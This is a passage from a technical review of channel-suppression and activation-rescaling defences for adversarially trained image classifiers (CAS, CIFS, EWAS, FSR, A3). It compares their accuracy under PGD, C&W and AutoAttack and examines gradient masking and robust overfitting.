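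The two groups got conflicting results when they attacked the module directly. Under PGD-20, Bai and colleagues measured 47.99% accuracy for CAS and 46.50% for the plain network, whereas Yan and colleagues measured 45.29% and 46.62%. This may be partly because Bai and colleagues seem to report the accuracy of the module's own prediction, since they list different natural accuracies for the module and the full network. The groups also used different numbers of modules and placed them in different positions.

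The evidence for masking is strong when an attack follows only the final output. It is more moderate for the joint loss, where PGD works but overestimates the network's robustness by several points. Bai and colleagues posted a revision of their paper in January 2022, after CIFS had appeared, and its abstract still describes CAS as improving the robustness of existing defences.

CIFS shows fewer signs of masking. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the attack targeted the final output or the joint loss. But Yan and colleagues attacked nine targets separately and reported the lowest of the nine average accuracies. A stronger test would count an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all nine attacks, as AutoAttack does with its four. The plain network has only one output to attack, so the comparison somewhat favours CIFS.

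### Later checkpoints and AutoAttack

The robustness gain from CIFS also depends on when training stops. Yan and colleagues compare networks mainly at the last epoch, when the plain ResNet-18 has already passed its most robust point. At each network's best checkpoint, CIFS scored 49.76% under PGD-100 and the plain network scored 49.47%, a difference of 29 images in 10,000.

On the larger WideResNet-28-10, CIFS was more robust than the plain network at the last epoch but less robust at the best checkpoint. In slides for their conference talk, Yan and colleagues give last-epoch accuracies under PGD-100 of 47.08% for the plain network, 47.25% for CAS and 51.51% for CIFS. At the best checkpoint, the plain network reached 54.17% and CIFS 52.03%. Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces the network's capacity by suppressing channels.

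CIFS thus seems mainly to prevent robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. Yan and colleagues defend the last-epoch comparison by arguing that networks trained too long are prone to robust overfitting.

CIFS also did not improve accuracy with every training method. With TRADES, it lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%. With friendly adversarial training, which starts with weaker attacks and strengthens them during training, it raised accuracy from 45.35% to 49.52%.

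In 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* retested both modules with their original code and recommended settings. The paper proposes a competing module, so its authors stood to gain from low scores for the older ones, but they did not build the plain network that outperformed the older modules. The next table compares the three evaluations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, in the last three columns.

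| Source | Training | Checkpoint | AutoAttack version | Plain | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 200 epochs | Last | All four attacks | 41.90 | 44.74 | Not tested |
| Bai and colleagues | 200 epochs | Best | All four attacks | 46.58 | 47.40 | Not tested |
| Yan and colleagues | 120 epochs | Last | Two attacks, 2,000 images | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | 100 epochs | Not stated | All four attacks | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 |

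The largest gain for CAS comes from the longest training. All three schedules lower the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, so the networks of Bai and colleagues trained for another 110 epochs at the lowest rate, which left more time for robust overfitting. Robust overfitting weakens the plain network, so any method that slows it looks better by comparison. At the best checkpoint, the gain from CAS is 0.8 points.

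The two available results for CIFS conflict. Yan and colleagues' gain of 2.2 points is about twice the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 2,000 images. The 2026 result comes from all four attacks and is the better evidence, although the paper does not state which checkpoint it used or how the attacks treated the modules' own predictions.

The 2026 results also show that PGD results can be misleading. Under PGD-100, both modules beat the plain network: CAS reached 48.93% and CIFS 49.45%, against 47.51%. Switching to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for the plain network, 5.5 for CAS and 5.8 for CIFS, which put both modules below the plain network.

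The same reversal or a similar loss appeared throughout the paper's tests, which covered ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, each with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. In all 18 combinations, the networks with CAS or CIFS scored 0.5 to 2.1 points lower under AutoAttack than the same network without either. *FACM* (2022), which also proposes a competing defence, reports a larger loss for CAS, from 47.2% for a WideResNet-16-4 trained with TRADES to 42.7% for one trained with TRADES and CAS.

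### Could over-active channels still cause errors?

CAS's failure does not prove that the over-active channels are harmless. The module chooses its multipliers by class, not by how much an attack has raised each channel. It also retrains the whole network, changes the attacks used for training and adds a prediction that an attacker can exploit. Suppression might have helped a little, while the added prediction might have done more harm.

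The failure fits the idea that attacks mostly turn one class's activations into another's. Suppose an attacked image of an airplane has the activations of an ordinary ship. The auxiliary classifier will then predict "ship", and CAS will keep the channels that support "ship" and suppress those that support "airplane". A module that relies on the same activations as the final layer is unlikely to correct such an error. CIFS has a better chance because the true class is often among the top two predictions, although this does not help the final layer choose between them.

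The matching CAS profiles are weak evidence too. An attack that fails completely leaves the activations close to their natural values, so the two curves can coincide even in a fragile network if the attack was poorly targeted. Bai and colleagues do not specify whether the PGD-20 images in those profiles came from an attack on the final output, the module or the joint loss. Repeating the plot with the attack that reduced the accuracy of Yan and colleagues' CAS network to 43.22% would show whether CAS had removed the excess.

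The CIFS results don't show whether over-activity causes overfitting or results from it. The plain network's profile comes from the last epoch. If the negative channels were already over-active around epoch 75, when the network was about as robust as the best CIFS network, suppressing the excess brought almost no benefit. If the excess appeared later, it might have contributed to the decline in robustness, or overfitting might have caused both the excess and the decline. Plotting the profile at the best checkpoint would show whether the excess appeared early or late.

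One of the 2026 tests removed channels more directly. The competing module learns a mask for each image and normally only weakens channels. Setting the masked channels to zero instead gave a robust accuracy of 46.55% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 46.72% with the module switched off, so removing them made little difference. But *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* does not show that the masked channels are the ones that attacks over-activate.

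A cleaner test would leave the plain network unchanged. For each attacked image that the network misclassifies, researchers could reset the roughly 150 over-active channels to their values on the natural image and recalculate the class scores. This requires only the final-layer weights and the two sets of activations.

If the reset corrected many more errors than resetting 150 randomly chosen channels, the excess activation would be an important part of how those attacks succeed. Researchers would then need to attack the network again with the 150 channels held at their natural values, to test whether changes in the other 362 alone can cause the same errors.

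## Accuracy gains reported without matching natural and adversarial activity

CAS and CIFS suppress suspect channels with the aim of making attacked images activate the network much as natural images do. Three later methods do not follow this approach. Element-wise activation scaling (EWAS) adjusts every position of a feature map separately, which reportedly makes the activations for natural and attacked images differ more. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR) repairs disturbed activations instead of discarding them. Activation amplification and attenuation (A3) produces a network in which some activity appears only on attacked images. All three methods have higher reported accuracy under attack, but much of the improvement depends on which attack was used.

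### Element-wise scaling and the 82% result

EWAS, from *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling*, works almost exactly like CAS, except that its auxiliary classifier does not average the feature maps first. The module therefore has a weight $M$ for every class, channel and position, and it multiplies each value by the weight for the guessed class $\hat y$:

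$$\tilde z_{k,i,j} = M_{\hat y,k,i,j}\; z_{k,i,j}$$

In the last stage of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this gives 8,192 multipliers per class instead of 512. The module can weaken a response in one corner of a map and leave the rest alone. The designers placed one module after the 15th layer and measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Network | Natural images | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
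| Plain adversarial training | 84.47 | 61.09 | 44.33 | 44.70 |
| EWAS | 84.73 | 65.78 | 64.84 | 82.35 |

The C&W attack lowers the accuracy of the EWAS network by only 2.38 percentage points. Either the network resists nearly every permitted change, or the attack failed to find the changes that would fool it. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, so a drop this small should be checked with an adaptive attack on the module.

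The FGSM result rules out the first possibility. FGSM and C&W are allowed to make the same changes to an image, so a network that misclassifies 34% of images under FGSM cannot be robust on 82% of them. An accuracy of 82% would also put a ResNet-18 almost nine points above the best network on RobustBench.

EWAS's designers ran an adaptive attack themselves and reported it in an appendix. They attacked a joint loss like that of CAS, with a weight $\lambda$ on the module's part. The headline results use $\lambda=0.01$. Because each PGD step depends only on the sign of the gradient, the module then determines a pixel's direction only where its own gradient is more than 100 times as large as the final output's. Larger weights made the attack much stronger:

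| Weight on the module's loss | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.33 | 84.60 |
| 0.01 (headline) | 64.84 | 82.35 |
| 0.1 | 56.22 | 60.91 |
| 1 | 46.99 | 46.95 |
| 10 | 46.66 | 46.79 |
| Plain network | 44.33 | 44.70 |

With a weight of zero, more images were classified correctly under PGD-20 than without an attack, as also happened with CAS. With a weight of 10, EWAS's advantage over the plain network fell from 20.5 to 2.3 points under PGD-20 and from 37.7 to 2.1 points under C&W. On a WideResNet, its advantage under PGD-20 fell from 12.8 to 0.1 points.

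C&W probably does so badly at 0.01 because the gradient of its score difference, unlike that of the cross-entropy, does not shrink on confident answers and so keeps outweighing the module's part.

The designers conclude that EWAS is still more robust than the plain network. However, the remaining two-point advantage was measured at the last epoch, and robust overfitting can lower the accuracy of plain adversarial training by more than two points.

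The AutoAttack test is inconclusive because it used only two of the four attacks, one version of PGD and Square Attack. EWAS scored 63.22%, the plain network 39.35% and CAS 65.31%. The CAS score suggests that the test was too weak, since Bai and colleagues measured at most 47.40% for CAS with plain adversarial training under the full AutoAttack. The abstract of the 2023 journal version still gives the 82.35% result.

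### A nearly identical module with the opposite profile

No other group seems to have retested EWAS itself. The closest substitute is in *FGAA*, where Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a module that performs the same multiplication as EWAS. They put two of these modules in a ResNet-18 and weighted the modules' loss by 2. The network's accuracy was 62.18% under PGD-20 and 86.62% under C&W, the latter slightly above its 86.19% on natural images.

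Attacking only the first module reduced accuracy to 40.92% under PGD-20 and 44.81% under C&W, both lower than the plain network's accuracy at either checkpoint. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 92.75% after an attack on only the second module and 58.88% after an attack on both together. An attacker who adds up all the modules' losses would therefore greatly overestimate this network's robustness.

Their AutoAttack results need similar caution. They report 56.20% accuracy for the plain network, which is higher than under PGD-20 or C&W. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so their 62.68% for the network with the modules is hard to trust.

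The two studies also disagree about activity. EWAS's designers plotted the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 for airplanes and found that natural and attacked images differed more than in networks with plain adversarial training, CAS or CIFS. They suggest that this may be a new direction for improving robustness. Kuang and colleagues found that their module brought the two kinds of image closer together, with a 29.69% smaller difference in firing frequency. They define an *overlap ratio* for the channels that fire on a natural image, $A$, and on its attacked copy, $A'$:

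$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{|A\cap A'|}{|A\cup A'|}$$

If a natural image activates 100 channels, its attacked copy activates 120, and 80 are active in both, the ratio of shared channels to all channels active in either is 80/140, or 0.57. This ratio compares each image with its own copy, so it avoids the mixing of classes that affects averages.

The EWAS plots measure magnitude by the largest value in each map, which may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of attack matters more. An attack that leaves accuracy near 85% can change the activations considerably without making the prediction wrong, and may even push them further toward the true class. If the images in the EWAS plots came from the headline attack, the network still classified most of them correctly. In that case, the plots show how the network responds to an ineffective attack, but not whether a robust network can respond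 differently to natural and attacked images.

### Repairing activations instead of discarding them

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object to suppression for a different reason. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that networks can learn from non-robust features, so activations that an attack disturbs might still contain information about the true class. Setting them to zero would discard that information.

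Whether the information survives depends on how the attack changes the activations. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0.2 on cats and 0.6 on dogs. If an attack adds 1.0 to both, they become 1.2 and 1.6, and subtracting 1.0 restores the original values. If the attack raises both to 1.5, the difference is lost and can't be recovered. Ilyas and colleagues' finding is about useful patterns in the data, so we can't use it to determine which of these happens inside an attacked network.

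FSR first separates the features. A small network of three convolutional layers gives each position of each map a robustness score $r$, which the module turns into a mask value between 0 and 1. Training adds random noise to the scores. At test time the noise terms cancel, and the mask simplifies to

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10r}}$$

This is the same function as the sigmoid mask in CIFS. The module uses it to split the feature map $f$ into a robust part $f^+ = m\,f$ and a non-robust part $f^- = (1-m)\,f$. An auxiliary classifier must predict the true class from $f^+$ and the highest-scoring wrong class from $f^-$, which teaches the network which values belong in each part.

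A second network, $R$, then calculates a correction from the non-robust part. Its training rewards corrections that let the auxiliary classifier recognise the true class. The module adds everything back together:

$$\tilde f = f^+ + f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-) = f + (1-m)\,R(f^-)$$

Since the two parts add up to the original map, FSR discards nothing. It adds a correction, mainly where the scores are low. Here are two positions with invented scores and corrections:

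| Original value | Score | Mask | Robust part | Non-robust part | $R$ | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.8 | 0.24 |

Discarding the non-robust part would leave 1.90 and 0.05, while recalibration leaves 2.02 and 0.24. A positive correction could have raised the second value instead.

Kim and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to compare recalibrating features with discarding them. They first trained the full module and passed on only some of its features at test time. They then trained new networks without one of the two steps.

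| Network | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.11% |
| Full FSR | 46.41% |
| Full FSR, only the robust part passed on | 45.82% |
| Full FSR, only the non-robust part passed on | 28.39% |
| Full FSR, only the recalibrated non-robust part passed on | 44.52% |
| Trained without recalibration | 44.96% |
| Trained without separation | 45.47% |

Discarding the non-robust part lowers accuracy by 0.59 points when done in the finished network and by 1.45 points when done from the start of training. Both results slightly favour recalibration.

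The non-robust part alone classifies 28.39% of attacked images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, even though its training pushes it toward a wrong class. This supports the claim that disturbed activations retain some information. The correction raises accuracy to 44.52%, but some of the increase may not come from the disturbed activations, because the separation network computes the mask from the whole feature map and the mask can therefore carry class information into the correction.

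The extra layers could also account for part of the improvement. FSR adds about 1.3 million parameters to a network of 11.2 million. Recalibrating the entire map without separation gains 1.36 of FSR's 2.30 points. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Kim and colleagues also recalibrated randomly chosen activations. Accuracy against the worst of four standard attacks was 46.77%, compared with 45.51% for the plain network and 48.34% for full FSR. Recalibrating arbitrary activations therefore helps, but choosing the right ones helps more. The A3 paper also criticizes FSR's extra layers for differing little from the rest of the network and being hard to interpret.

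FSR avoids the main weakness of CAS and EWAS because it does not guess a class to choose its multipliers and uses the auxiliary classifier only in training. An ordinary attack on the final output therefore follows the gradient through both added networks. When Kim and colleagues replaced the smooth mask with one that switches abruptly between 0 and 1, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 44.26%, almost the same as for the plain network.

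FSR's advantage over the plain network was 13 points under the gradient-free NAttack, tested on 1,000 images, compared with 2.3 points under AutoAttack. A large gain under one attack is therefore weak evidence of a large gain under a stronger set of attacks.

The later tests by A3's designers confirm that FSR gives a small benefit in most cases. FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 45.92% for ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Across 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method, it scored higher than the same network without FSR in 14 and lower in four.

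FSR is an argument against discarding activations, but it does not show that natural and attacked images can have different activity in a robust network. Kim and colleagues published no channel profiles, but they compared each attacked image's features with those of natural images and let the five most similar natural images vote on its class. The vote was correct for 66.21% of attacked images with the robust part alone and for 70.91% with the full output. Recalibration thus seems to move attacked images closer to natural images of their own class, which fits the idea that natural and attacked features should match.

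### Making the disturbance worse in training

A3, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, sits directly after the last block of ResNet-18, so it rescales the penultimate layer. It first uses the 512 channel activations to calculate a mask $m_k$ close to 0 or 1 for each channel. It then adds up the absolute values in every feature map. If $s_1$ is the total for all channels and $s_2$ the total for the channels that the mask selects, the scaling factor is

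$$f_m = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

Each channel's *scale* is $f_m$ if the mask selects it and $1-f_m$ if not. The module has two modes, which differ only in a sign:

$$z_{\text{att}} = z\,(1-\text{scale}), \qquad z_{\text{amp}} = z\,(1+\text{scale})$$

Suppose the total is 100 and the selected channels account for 30. Then $f_m = \ln 31/\ln 101 = 0.74$, and the multipliers are:

| Channels | Attenuation | Amplification |
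|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.26 | 1.74 |
| Not selected | 0.74 | 1.26 |

Attenuation shrinks every channel, but the selected ones most. Amplification enlarges every channel and gives the selected ones more influence. If the selected channels hold so little activity that $f_m$ falls below one half, attenuation instead shrinks the unselected channels most, and amplification gives those channels more influence.

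The network predicts using only attenuation and uses amplification during training as an example of what to avoid. One added loss applies whenever an attacked image has a higher cross-entropy with attenuation than with amplification. Another pulls the class scores of natural and attacked images together under attenuation and pushes them away from the amplified scores. These losses push the mask toward selecting channels whose amplification harms the prediction.

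A3's designers then changed the mode of the finished network at test time. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, along with those of the plain network:

| Network | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| A3, switched off | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| A3, attenuation | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
| A3, amplification | 50.38 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
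| A3, selected channels set to zero | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| A3, only selected channels kept | 19.65 | 16.34 | 15.13 |

Under AutoAttack, A3 is 3.00 points more accurate than the plain network, and 2.44 of those points remain when the module is switched off. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training with the module and its losses rather than from rescaling channels at test time. The loss that ranks attenuation above amplification seems to matter most, since accuracy fell to 45.41% without it.

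Setting the selected channels to zero gave accuracy 0.73 points lower than attenuating them. The designers take this as evidence that suppression loses useful information. The evidence is weak, because zeroing the channels was almost as good as leaving them unchanged, and the selected channels alone classify only 32.40% of images correctly, even without an attack.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

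A3's accuracy is 11.38 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. The difference is 4.84 points both for the plain network and for the A3-trained network with the module switched off. Training with A3 gains 2.44 points over the plain network under either attack. Keeping the module on at test time adds another 7.10 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack, so the module evidently makes PGD-20 in particular less effective.

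Lower confidence may explain this. Attenuation shrinks the activations and hence the class scores. Under PGD-100, the average confidence of wrong answers was 43.78% with attenuation and 63.77% in the plain network. When confidence is low, more of the wrong classes have substantial probabilities and contribute to the cross-entropy gradient. PGD may then push the image toward several classes at once instead of the easiest one. C&W concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class and lowers accuracy to 52.33%, while PGD-100 leaves it at 57.01%.

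If this explanation is right, PGD-20 accuracy is a poor basis for designing the module. The designers chose the logarithms in $f_m$ because they "significantly" outperformed the alternatives. Replacing them with the simple ratio $s_2/s_1$ lowered accuracy by 6.71 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.43 under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

One could test the explanation by attacking the network with the A3 module switched off, then classifying the resulting images with it switched on. If those images fooled the network more often than ordinary PGD images did, the module would be misdirecting the attack.

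A3's designers checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as attacks used more steps or a larger bound, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was weaker than the attacks that do. A3 also scored 0.87 to 4.26 points higher than the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations. This is much better evidence than there is for EWAS, but none of these attacks specifically targets the mask. Even the full AutoAttack can miss a defence's weak point. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that it significantly overestimates the robustness of networks that add a "dummy" class to absorb attacked images.

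### Can a robust network respond differently to attacked images?

The A3 paper also includes histograms of average activation size in the last block for natural and attacked images. In the plain network, the two histograms were similar. In the network trained with A3, attacked images had an extra peak at low values, even before the module rescaled the activations. Attenuation moved this peak close to zero, while amplification made the histograms overlap again.

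The plain network's similar histograms are consistent with the nearly matching magnitude curves that Bai and colleagues found after adversarial training. Histograms can hide changes in individual channels, as can magnitude curves when the channels are sorted separately for each curve. The extra peak is more informative because reordering channels could not produce it. It also lies at the low end, so it is not the excess activity that CAS and CIFS are designed to suppress.

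With A3 switched off, the network uses the features before rescaling. It then scored 46.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.28% for the plain network, so the network with less similar histograms was more robust. This is the best evidence among the three methods that robustness does not require matched activity. But if the histograms show PGD images, the peak may partly reflect an attack that worked poorly against this network. Histograms of AutoAttack images, separated by whether the attack succeeded, would be more convincing.

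In principle, a network can be robust even if its channels activate differently on natural and adversarial images. Under the class-score formula, a ten-class prediction depends on nine differences between class scores, each a weighted sum of the 512 channel activations, so there are at least 503 independent ways to change the activations without changing any of these differences. For example, a channel with the same weight for every class could be active on all attacked images and no natural ones without affecting the network's robustness.

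Matched activity is thus sufficient if it holds for every image, but it is not necessary. The network has to score the true class highest, which restricts only certain combinations of channels. For example, one of A3's losses pulls the class scores of natural and attacked images together without requiring their activations to match.

Some methods do match the activations directly, and their results depend on how they do it. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) penalized the distance between the last-layer features of each natural image and its attacked copy. This penalty pulls the attacked features toward the natural ones, but also the natural features toward the attacked ones. They found that the second pull conflicted strongly with learning to classify, and removed it by treating the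 natural features as fixed.

They also changed *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel using its mean and spread over a batch of images. During training, they calculated these statistics separately for natural and attacked images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* introduced this separation in 2019. It treated the two kinds of image as coming from different distributions and found that mixing their statistics weakened robustness.

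For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Matching method | Natural images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions, shared statistics | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| One direction, shared statistics | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Both directions, separate statistics | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| One direction, separate statistics | 85.51% | 49.30% |

One-way matching helped only when training used separate channel means and spreads for natural and attacked images. The most robust of the four networks therefore learned to match features, but its training also allowed these statistics to differ.
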